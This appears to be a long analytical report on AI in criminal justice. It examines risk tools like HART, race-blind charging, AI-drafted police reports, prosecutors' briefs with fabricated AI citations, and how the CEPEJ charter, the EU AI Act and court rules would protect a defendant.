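An update can change every judge's assistant at once, sometimes for the worse. On the car accident test, GPT-4o scored 90% and the newer GPT-4.1 scored 50%. Suppliers also withdraw models. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis could finish their follow-up tests, so they had to switch to its successor. An appeal court that wanted to rerun the model behind a judgment could also find that it was no longer available.

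A shared model could also slow the development of the law because, like the alerts that flag unusual sentences, it pulls judges towards what courts have already done. When Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, the Kansas cap was good law and GPT-5's answers would have been correct. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The judges who quietly avoided the cap in the experiment did not contribute to that change, which required an open challenge and a court willing to say that the existing law was wrong. A model can help a lawyer write such a challenge. But if the trial judge's AI assistant reliably recommends following existing law, and she is too busy to disagree, fewer challenges will succeed in the trial court, and litigants who can't afford an appeal will remain bound by the old rule.

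## What does AI in the prosecutor's office mean for the defence?

An AI assistant in a judge's chambers can influence only the cases a judge decides. In the United States, most convictions come from guilty pleas, and police and prosecutors drop or divert many other cases before anyone argues them in court. If Pavel Horn pleads guilty to burglary, his judge will ask whether he understands the plea. She probably won't test the police report or the program that picked out 212 of his 60,000 messages.

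Prosecutors are a party to the case and aren't expected to be as neutral as a judge, but they have duties that an ordinary litigant doesn't, above all to disclose evidence that helps the accused. They also have wide discretion over whom to charge and with what. The King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office's *Filing and Disposition Standards* (2026) counts these choices among "the criminal justice system's most important decisions". If an AI tool makes a mistake at the charging stage, the defence lawyer may be the only person with a reason to look for it.

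### Who gets diverted?

Diversion takes a suspect out of the normal path to prosecution, usually on conditions. In Durham, in north-east England, the police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide who was eligible. Although HART was a police tool, it affected which cases reached prosecutors. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes how researchers installed it in mid-2016. They had trained it on 104,000 custody records. Each record covered one occasion when the police held a suspect, so the same person could appear more than once.

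HART rated a suspect "high" if it forecast a serious offence within two years, "moderate" if it forecast a less serious offence, and "low" if it forecast none. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* explains that only suspects rated moderate could join Checkpoint, the force's rehabilitation programme.

The forecast came from a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose votes determine the suspect's class. Each tree reaches its vote through a series of tests on the suspect's data. This method lets designers choose which mistakes they most want to avoid. Suppose 10 out of 100 suspects will commit a serious offence. One setting marks 16 people as high risk and catches 6 of the 10. Another setting, which treats a missed serious offender as much worse than a false alarm, marks 33 people and catches 8. It finds two more serious offenders, but it also bars 15 more people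 from Checkpoint who would not have committed a serious offence. Choosing between these settings is a policy choice, like choosing the cut-off on a risk score, but a defence lawyer would find it much harder to spot.

The defence would also find it hard to know whether to complain about an error. If the police record wrongly showed an extra arrest, correcting it might move a high-risk suspect into the moderate class and get him into Checkpoint, but the same correction might lower a moderate-risk suspect's rating and shut him out. A lawyer could work out the effect on paper with the PSA's points table, but she would have to run the model if it were a random forest.

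HART seems to have predicted reoffending only slightly better than custody sergeants did, according to preliminary research reported in Thompson (2022), *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Critics worried that HART discriminated against the poor. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* quotes a warning that arrests would become training data for later versions of the model, creating a cycle of ever more police attention.

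Durham stopped using HART in 2021, citing the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. According to Fair Trials, the force has not released figures on how many people it diverted or charged after a HART assessment. Without those figures, nobody outside the force can tell whether the tool kept people out of court or excluded them from Checkpoint.

### Charging without seeing race

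Other software hides information from prosecutors instead of giving them a forecast. *Blind Justice*, by Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, describes an algorithm that masks race in the files prosecutors use to decide on charges. In Horn's case, it might black out his name and any description of his skin or hair.

San Francisco tried race-blind charging in 2019. Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* (2019) reported that prosecutors made a first decision from an edited police report, then read the full report and could change that decision. The office recorded every change for later analysis. California made race-blind charging compulsory from January 2025. Walker's *CA Attorney General Issues Guidelines for Prosecutors to Implement Race-blind Charging* explains that, under the law, a prosecutor who hasn't seen the masked details must make the initial evaluation.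 Some offices were not ready. Law360 reported that San Francisco's district attorney, whose office had hosted the pilot, said she needed about $1.4 million more for software and about seven extra staff.

The likely benefit of race-blind charging is modest. Axios cites a 2017 study which indicated that charging decisions were not the main source of racial disparities in San Francisco's justice system. If the police stop Black suspects more often, the prosecutor still receives the reports of those stops, redacted or not. Tambornino, in *Justice without Sight*, asks whether race can disappear from a system that it has shaped for so long. A randomised trial would help, and Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind* describes one with up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. The trial's registration, titled *Blind Justice*, gives dates in the first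 half of 2025 but lists the trial as still in development.

The record of changed decisions may be more useful to the defence than the redaction. Suppose a prosecutor chooses a misdemeanour after reading Horn's masked file, then a felony after reading the full file. There may be a good reason for the change, such as a detail that the software hid by accident. But a lawyer who could obtain both decisions would have something specific to ask about, which is rare in a challenge to a charging decision.

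### Police reports that officers didn't write

Charging decisions depend heavily on the police report. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* traces the report's influence on charges, pretrial detention, plea bargains and sentencing. It identifies minor cases, where nobody investigates much further, as the greatest concern. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts the report from the camera's audio, and the officer then edits and signs it.

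Prosecutors disagree about police reports written with AI. The US Justice Department's COPS Office quotes the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, who extended the use of Draft One from minor incidents to all cases after district attorneys told him they were impressed with the reports. In King County, which includes Seattle, prosecutors told the police in September 2024 that they would not accept narratives produced with AI. In a memo published by GeekWire, Daniel Clark, the chief deputy of the office's main criminal division, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene (also quoted in Newstalk 870's *King County Prosecutor Won't Accept A.I. Written Police Reports*). King County was the first US prosecutor's office to announce such a refusal, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025).

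An error like that is dangerous because everything around it reads well. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues asked 92 police supervisors, who averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, to rate 80 reports without knowing which involved AI. Draft One had helped write 20 of them. The supervisors were no better than chance at identifying those 20. They rated the AI reports about the same as the others overall but lower for accuracy, at roughly the 36th percentile compared with the 50th.

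The accuracy result is statistically fragile, since it was one of several comparisons and only just reached significance. It also concerns how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how well they matched events. The approval rates are more worrying, because supervisors approved about 22% of reports at the first attempt whether or not AI had helped to write them. If supervisors sense that a report is less accurate but approve it just as often, their experience doesn't protect the defendant, and the ACLU has less reason to take comfort from the idea that experienced managers aren't fooled by AI prose.

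Draft One also works from a transcript, so it misses whatever the microphone didn't pick up. If Horn silently points to a warehouse door that was already open, the draft won't mention it unless the officer remembers to add it. If Horn says "I was in there last week, for the job" and the draft reads "Horn admitted entering the warehouse", an officer who reads that the same evening may come to remember it as what he heard. The ACLU thinks better software can't solve this contamination of memory.

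Horn's lawyer would want to compare the draft with the recording and the final report. In a 2025 investigation, the digital rights group EFF found that Draft One did not save its drafts, which made this impossible. The officer pasted the text into a report, and the original disappeared when he closed the window.

California changed that for its police in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police who write a report with AI to state this in the report and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on. The California Legislature's *SB 524* lists the state's public defenders' association as the bill's source, and the bill reflects this by preserving the records a defence lawyer would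 ask for.

The law has gaps. It covers programs that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it. A draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, which will make it harder for the defence to confront him with it as an earlier version of his story. Keeping the draft also doesn't ensure that the defence gets it in time. If the prosecutor's plea offer to Horn expires on Friday and the draft arrives a month later, Horn has to decide without it.

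### Invented cases in prosecutors' briefs

Errors in court filings are easier to catch, because the defence receives the document and can look up the citations. In Nevada County, California, that was only the start of the defence's work. Prosecutors there filed six briefs with false citations in four felony cases between August and November 2025. Santina, White and colleagues (2026), in *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, give a detailed chronology, though they represent one of the defendants, Kyle Kjoller, and were asking the court to punish the prosecutors. These are the original briefs in each case:

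| Defendant | Filed | Who found the errors | Prosecutors withdrew or fully corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | 8 August 2025 | Judge, 28 August | 28 August 2025 |
| McGrath | 13 August 2025 | Defence, 30 October | 5 January 2026 |
| Kjoller | 4 September 2025 | Defence, 17 September | 27 February 2026 |
| Mosley | 11 September 2025 | Defence, 12 November | 15 January 2026 |

The remaining two briefs were "corrected" versions for McGrath and Mosley that still contained false citations.

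McGrath and Mosley had asked for mental health treatment in place of prosecution. The first McGrath brief opposed this with 12 cases and constitutional provisions, of which only one was both real and accurately cited throughout. In Kjoller's case, prosecutors were defending his detention before trial. They cited three cases that don't exist, and one of the references led to a ruling on whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon. The Court of Appeal later agreed that his detention was unlawful and ordered a new bail hearing. (His trial still ended in convictions on several firearms charges, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors*.)

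When the defence complained, Lydia Stuart, second-in-command of the prosecutors' office, said the cases were real and suggested that the complaint might be unethical. She has since described her questions as "inquisitive" and said she was only stating a general principle. In February 2026 the office conceded that the errors bore "all the markings" of generative AI. It had reviewed 18 months of its briefs and found citation problems that it called minor. Santina and colleagues say it hadn't told them which cases had these problems. A defendant who pleaded guilty after one of those briefs cannot judge whether the problem was minor.

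The Court of Appeal at first refused to hear the matter. The law firm Horvitz & Levy explains that the California Supreme Court sent it back in January 2026 with an order to make the prosecutors show why they should not face sanctions. In August, CalMatters reported on a sworn account by Madison Maxwell, the former prosecutor who wrote most of the briefs. She said that Stuart had urged staff to use AI without any training or policy, and had refused to let her report the mistakes to the court immediately. Maxwell also blamed an illness and could not say which errors came from AI. That month the Court of Appeal announced that it would appoint a referee to take evidence, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

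Georgia's Supreme Court moved faster in a case with higher stakes. Hannah Payne was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes when she asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft both her brief and a proposed order, and did not check the citations. The trial judge denied Payne's request in an order largely in Leslie's words. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Land (2026) wrote for the court that nine citations in the order were fictitious or did not support the point. The justices vacated the order, barred Leslie from appearing before them for six months, and directed that neither side's lawyers write the new one. That last instruction is the most useful for other courts. As in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the judge had signed a party's draft with its errors, and here nobody seems to have caught them until the case reached the state's highest court.

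The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that a judge sanctioned the district attorney, Xavier Solis, for citing false authorities in a burglary case and for breaking a local policy that required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The judge also dismissed the case, though lawyers told CBS News that he did so for other reasons (*Kenosha County, Wisconsin judge sanctions prosecutor over AI use in court filings*). If prosecutors obey it, a disclosure rule like Kenosha's spares the defence months of argument over where an error came from.

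### When only one side has the tool

Under equality of arms, Horn should at least be able to test what the prosecutor's software did to his case. His lawyer could be allowed to search the phone messages with the same program, without the prosecutor seeing her searches, since her search terms would reveal her strategy. She should also receive the draft of the police report and the recording before any deadline to plead. The proposed Rule 707, which covers trial evidence, would not guarantee that.

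Defence lawyers can use AI too, and they may gain more from it than prosecutors do. A public defender with no investigator could have a language model compare a police report with the transcript of the footage, or build a chronology from a 900-page file. AI could also have found the Nevada County errors sooner. Even simple software can check whether a cited case exists, and a recent model given the full text can usually check whether the case supports the point. Defenders make the same mistakes as prosecutors. The Sacramento Bee notes that a federal judge fined a public defender $1,500 for citing non-existent case law and then playing down the error.

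But with AI, producing a brief takes less work than answering one, which most hurts the side with less money. Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief* quotes Kjoller's lawyers, who wrote that the county's public defender handles most criminal cases on less than half the district attorney's budget, and that neither that office nor the trial judges could check every citation in every brief. Courts could shift some of this work back to prosecutors by requiring them to attach the relevant pages of each case they cite.

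Better software won't help a defender who lacks the material to put into it. The police hold the footage, the drafts and the phone, and prosecutors decide what to pass on and when. In an afternoon, a language model could search all 60,000 of Horn's messages for one that clears him, but only if his lawyer has all of them and not just the 212 that the prosecutor's program selected.

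## What do the CEPEJ charter, the AI Act and court rules require?

If Pavel Horn's lawyer asked about the judge's AI summary or the formula behind Horn's risk score, she could cite several sets of rules on AI, but few would give her a right she could enforce today. The CEPEJ charter, the best-known European text, is not binding. The EU's AI Act is, but its main duties for court software don't start until December 2027. Courts have also written rules for their own judges, which differ on whether a judge who uses AI must tell the parties.

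### The charter's five principles

CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) is meant for companies and public bodies that design, buy or regulate tools for processing court decisions and data. It predates ChatGPT by almost four years and sets out five principles, each in less than a page.

Under the principle of respect for fundamental rights, designers should preferably build the rules of a fair trial into a tool from the start, so that compliance doesn't depend on whoever uses it. Courts must make sure the tool doesn't undermine access to a judge, equality of arms or judicial independence. A deviation alert could meet this requirement if only the judge sees it, but would not if it also goes to the court president.

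Under the CEPEJ charter's principle of non-discrimination, both designers and courts must ensure that a tool doesn't reproduce or aggravate existing discrimination. They must take particular care with sensitive data, which includes socio-economic background as well as race and health. The charter doesn't define discrimination statistically, so it can't settle the argument over COMPAS and race. Northpointe could still cite predictive parity in the tool's defence, and ProPublica could still cite the false positive rates against it. Broward County's use of COMPAS on women is a clearer failure, because the scores there overstated women's risk.

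Under the principle of quality and security, designers should work in mixed teams with judges, lawyers and social scientists. The court decisions they use to train a model should come unaltered from certified sources. (The English text calls this "intangible data", apparently a mistranslation of a French word for something that nobody may change.) Courts should store and run the models in a secure environment. ChatGPT, as the intern in Judge Neals's chambers used it, met neither the data requirement nor the security requirement, because the court had no control over the texts its maker had trained it on or the servers it ran on.

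The principle of transparency, impartiality and fairness is the weakest of the five, because designers may balance it against trade secrets. CEPEJ's first option is to publish the source code and documentation. If trade secrets prevent this, designers can explain in plain language what the tool does, how well it performs and what errors it risks, and independent experts can audit or certify it. The PSA does well on transparency because anyone can read its points table. COMPAS doesn't meet the first option but might meet the second if its owner let auditors examine it. An audit would be an improvement, but it still wouldn't have let Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS inputs, work out his correct score.

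CEPEJ calls the last principle "under user control", and users include both judges and litigants. Judges must be able to review the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from it. Litigants must be told whether the result is binding and whether AI has processed their case, and they may object so that a court hears the case directly. Louisiana's TIGER would fail this principle because its score can block a prisoner's early release. It is less clear what Horn would achieve by objecting, since a court is already hearing his case. He may therefore have a right to know about the AI summary of his file but no right to refuse it.

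### Which uses does the charter encourage?

An appendix to the charter ranks possible uses of AI in four groups:

| Ranking | Uses |
|---|---|
| Encouraged | Searching case law; chatbots and templates that help people find and use the law; statistics for managing courts |
| Possible, with considerable precautions | Compensation scales in some civil disputes; support for settlement outside court; online dispute resolution; mapping where crimes occur |
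| Only after more scientific study | Profiling judges; forecasting court decisions |
| Only with the most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases; tying judges to the mass of earlier decisions |

Xavier Ronsin and Vasileios Lampos, who helped write the charter's background study, had direct experience of predictive justice, so their caution about forecasting carries some weight. Ronsin headed the appeal court at Rennes, which had taken part in the 2017 test of prediction software, and Lampos was one of the researchers behind the 79% result on Strasbourg judgments.

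The appendix is less careful about risk scores. It names COMPAS and HART, the Durham police tool, and asserts that such systems raised the risk factor for the entire African-American population. But nobody outside Northpointe has seen the COMPAS formula, ProPublica's figures don't show that it used race, and HART assessed suspects in north-east England, not the United States. CEPEJ's better argument is that a purely statistical approach is deterministic and leaves too little room for rehabilitation. It would still welcome software that helps probation services collect information faster for a person to assess.

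The last entry in the table, which CEPEJ calls a "quantity-based norm", applies whenever a system shows a judge what all the other judges have decided and she is expected to follow them. CEPEJ rejects this because a large number of decisions cannot replace the law. Yet it puts court statistics, including performance indicators, in the top group. These can also influence a judge's rulings if they make her look slow. As its only safeguard, CEPEJ recommends that judges help introduce such tools and interpret the results.

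Drafting judgments doesn't appear in the ranking at all, although it has since become one of the most disputed uses of AI in courts.

### From principles to a questionnaire

Oberto (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*, describes the charter as soft law, which guides but doesn't bind. Under CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), public bodies and companies should regularly review how they apply the principles and explain any that they don't follow. Independent authorities "could" check on them. A court that ignores the charter faces no penalty, and Horn can't appeal on the ground that a tool breaches it. He could at most use the charter to support an argument under Article 6 of the ECHR.

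In a note published with the charter, CEPEJ (2018) encouraged certification that would be renewed regularly, which might have given the principles more force. A Council of Europe feasibility study later proposed indicators for each principle. For everyday use, though, courts have a form that they fill in themselves.

The form is CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023), which CEPEJ revised in June 2025. It lists 14 risks and asks 29 questions, and it is meant for the officials who buy or develop court software. Some answers lead to a warning that "you should reconsider deploying this AI system". They include the following:

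- The court can't clearly say what problem the system should solve, or in what setting.
- The system makes decisions but can't consistently give legal grounds for them.
- An audit has found a potentially discriminatory bias, but nobody can identify its cause.
- The court has no procedure to stop anyone altering the data before training.
- Nobody can audit the source code or the training data, and this is likely to make the trial unfair or put one side at a disadvantage.

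If Wisconsin's corrections department had filled in this form before adopting COMPAS, the last point should have led it to reject the software, or at least to negotiate with Northpointe. The form would be a useful addition to any contract for court software.

The form's main weakness is that it has no question about how often the system is wrong. Officials only have to say whether it is "likely to provide erroneous or misleading results", and if so, they can tick a box for giving users recommendations. A tool that predicts only slightly better than chance, like the PSA's violence flag in Multnomah County, could get the same ticks as a good one. The form also has no question about whether anyone has tested the system on local defendants. For systems that affect a person's liberty, it includes a question about whether they encourage release over incarceration, but answering "no" triggers no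 warning.

The supplier may also complete the form as part of its bid. CEPEJ sensibly recommends that a supervisory group then discuss the answers, but the group would have little to discuss without error rates. Adding a question that asks for false positives and false negatives in each group of defendants would help more than several of the existing questions.

### CEPEJ's rules for generative AI

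CEPEJ's December 2025 guidelines cover language models, which the charter left out. They aren't binding either, though parts are worded like a statute. AI outputs "shall never be binding on judges", and judges need not use them or specifically justify departing from them. CEPEJ also advises designers against making models as persuasive as possible.

Letting judges ignore a suggestion without writing an explanation would remove much of the pressure that an alert creates, but the court would learn nothing from unexplained overrides. Judges could record their reasons voluntarily, in a file that their superiors can't read.

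CEPEJ also rules out fully automated judgments, because everyone must have access to a human judge. Courts should run models on publicly controlled infrastructure, or else have a formal contract that forbids the supplier to retrain its models on court data without permission. If an AI system causes harm, the state should compensate the victim and may not use the system's complexity as an excuse. State liability would matter to Horn, since he probably couldn't sue the judge and has no contract with the supplier.

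Courts should introduce generative AI in stages. After training staff and setting up oversight, they can begin with tasks such as extracting names and dates from documents. In the second stage, they can add routine orders and hearing minutes, and compare work done with and without the tool. The third stage covers case-law research, summaries of appeals and, at its end, draft decisions in highly standardised procedures. Each step of this stage needs separate approval and a plan for reversing it. CEPEJ suggests pilots in cases such as payment orders and small claims, where all the evidence is in documents.

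In cases where someone could lose their liberty, AI should provide only technical support. Horn's judge could probably use AI to index the 900-page file, but not to draft the reasons for his conviction.

Some passages in the CEPEJ guidelines are hard to reconcile with each other or with the technology. For example, judges may opt out of AI suggestions, but procedural law should determine in advance when the system is used, so that judges don't have to switch it on. CEPEJ also wants courts to use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. No large language model fully does that, so a literal reading would forbid the very models the guidelines are about.

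The Council of Europe also opened a treaty for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It binds the states that ratify it, so Oberto treats it as hard law. Those states must take measures to keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice, but they can largely choose which ones. HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of an AI system, accompanies the treaty but is voluntary.

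### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country. It bans a few practices and allows others only under conditions. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a journal's edition of the Act, explains that suppliers must meet certain requirements before putting high-risk systems on the market.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a specific set of facts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), helping with either task is enough to qualify. The Act's explanatory *Recital 61*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that courts are included because these systems could affect fair trials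 and carry risks of bias, error and opacity.

Under the AI Act, a system's risk class depends on the purpose its supplier declares, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. A company that sells a general chatbot without mentioning courts therefore stays outside the high-risk class. But a court that officially adapts the chatbot to draft judgments may take on the supplier's duties.

Purely ancillary administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, don't count as high-risk. A tool that does fall within the listed uses can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for an assessment. A tool that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions can also be exempt, provided it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. This might exempt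 a program that compares sentences after judges have signed them. An alert that appears before Horn's judge signs is harder to exempt, because its purpose is to make her reconsider. The supplier initially decides whether its own tool is exempt, but it can never exempt a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or behaviour.

The Act bans using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Software that listed Horn as a likely burglar because of his age and neighbourhood would be illegal. Once the police have arrested him over an actual burglary, a tool can support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to that crime. The ban therefore has little effect on courts, where nearly every defendant already faces a charge.

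Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects and, in their view, harms their rights. The court would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Horn could learn that a score counted against him, but the article doesn't clearly entitle him to the weights.

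Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems of this kind will apply from 2 December 2027, after EU lawmakers postponed them from August 2026. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court could therefore buy a risk tool in November 2027 and use it for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

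### Five court tools under the AI Act

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They aren't binding, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects regulators to use them as a benchmark. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* sets out the examples for courts. Applied to five common tools, the guidelines give these results:

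| Tool | High-risk? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription of hearings | No | The software also selects the key arguments or makes recommendations |
| Case-law search | No, if it searches by keyword or area of law | It analyses the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply |
| Draft judgments | Yes | Nothing, if the tool drafts the reasoning or the decision |
| Recidivism score | Yes | Nothing, because the tool profiles people |
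| Case allocation | No | The software also assesses legal questions, such as whether the court has jurisdiction |

Horn's judge might use the same search product in two ways. If she types "burglary, first offence", it works as a search engine. If it reads Horn's file and proposes precedents that fit, it influences how she applies the law, so it belongs in the high-risk class. The distinction is sensible, but suppliers increasingly put both functions behind one search box. The Commission responds by assessing the combined system, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into modules that look harmless.

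Under the same approach, the two German tools for mass claims may be classified differently. Frauke, which suggested passages for judgments, resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples. OLGA only sorts similar claims, so it could qualify for an exemption.

The Commission's treatment of transcription is more questionable. Suppose Horn says "I wasn't in the warehouse" and the transcript reads "I was in the warehouse". The Commission accepts that such errors may affect fundamental rights, but it doesn't count transcription as help with interpreting the facts. That exclusion is tolerable as long as the court keeps the recording and gives both sides time to check it.

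Case allocation is the hardest exemption to defend. The Commission regards it as an administrative task that doesn't affect justice in individual cases, at least when the software considers workload, specialisation and holidays. But as the example based on Poland's system showed, a small change to the case weights can replace a lenient judge in the draw with a strict one. Horn would have to rely on the Court of Justice's October 2026 ruling on that system, because the AI Act would give him no protection.

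The AI Act may not apply to simple tools. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A published points table like the PSA's might fall outside that definition, even though a high score could affect Horn as much as one from a more complex model.

### Where courts' own rules differ

Courts can write rules for their own staff without waiting for legislators, and many have. The charter that the EU's Court of Justice adopted for itself in January (CJEU, 2026) warns that automation bias could freeze the development of case law and favour certain legal cultures. It requires judges and advocates general to stay in full control of proceedings.

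Most courts agree that a judge must make the decision and check what AI produces. They disagree more about drafting and disclosure:

| Rules | What may AI do? | Must the judge tell the parties? |
|---|---|---|
| CEPEJ guidelines (2025) | Draft decisions in highly standardised procedures, after earlier stages have gone well | Yes |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court (2024) | Support the judge, but not replace legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence | Yes |
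| Quebec (2026) | Assist, but not replace a judge's reasoning | No duty to do so |
| England and Wales (2025) | Summarise text and help with administration; not recommended for legal research or analysis | Generally not |
| US federal courts, interim guidance (2025) | Assist with care, but not take over core judicial functions | Judges should consider it |
| Kerala High Court, India (2025) | Help with approved tasks, but never reach findings or judgments | The court must log each use |

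The English approach treats AI like other preparatory work, which judges don't generally have to describe. That is reasonable for correcting spelling or tidying a paragraph, which the parties don't need to know about, but less convincing when a model has summarised the witness evidence. The parties know what is in the file, so they are the most likely to notice an omission in the summary, but only if they know the judge used one.

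A log like Kerala's is useful even if the parties don't see it at first, because an appeal court can later check what happened. The American guidance gives individual judges the most discretion, so one litigant may learn much more than another in the same courthouse about how a judge prepared their case.

In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act will make it harder for courts not to disclose their use of AI, because Horn can't ask a court to explain the role of a high-risk system if he doesn't know that the judge used one. CEPEJ also wants procedural rules that require the parties to disclose their own use of AI and penalize them if they don't. A court that imposes this duty on lawyers should find it hard to exempt its judges.

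Most judges won't have time to read all the available guidance. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has guidelines for courts, with separate advice for institutions and individual judges. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) reviews the main international texts and proposes a further approach for judges and prosecutors.

### How well would these rules protect a defendant?

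Nobody enforces the charter, though its defenders can argue that soft law often works through other instruments. A ministry can write the assessment form into a contract, and a lawyer can cite the guidelines when arguing that a secret score made a trial unfair. Both routes depend on somebody choosing to use them, and neither helps a defendant whose lawyer doesn't know about CEPEJ.

The AI Act sets penalties, but each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. Regulators also may not interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. This protects judicial independence, but it means an appeal court will often be the only body able to correct a tool's error in a particular case.

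*The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* criticises the Act for being based on product safety and data protection law. The Act has no chapter on public authorities, and it doesn't directly address how they should give reasons for a decision that comes from an opaque model. This gap is smaller in courts, because human rights law already requires a reasoned judgment. The Act can also make that right easier to use, because suppliers of high-risk systems must tell their customers how accurate the system is. Horn's lawyer could therefore ask the court for a figure that Wisconsin didn't have when it sentenced Eric Loomis.

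The exemptions are a more serious problem. CEPEJ's database, as Oberto described it in 2024, listed 46 AI systems for judges, of which only 14 supported decisions. Many of the others searched, sorted, transcribed or anonymised documents, and most such tools would be exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission can reasonably argue that strict rules for every court program would waste money and delay useful tools, but it could have treated allocation differently without imposing the same burden on software that checks court fee payments.

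The rules rely most on human oversight, which assumes an attentive judge. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to enable judges to notice automation bias, but the experiments on wrong advice suggest that people can reject a machine's answer and still be influenced by it. Courts must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have softened the Act's general training duty. The original text required suppliers and users to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, while the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to take measures to support it.

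None of these duties gives a judge more time, and a court could comply with them on paper without knowing whether its judges catch errors. CEPEJ's staged pilots come closer to testing this, because courts are supposed to compare results, look for bias in decisions and study how judges use a tool before they roll it out further.
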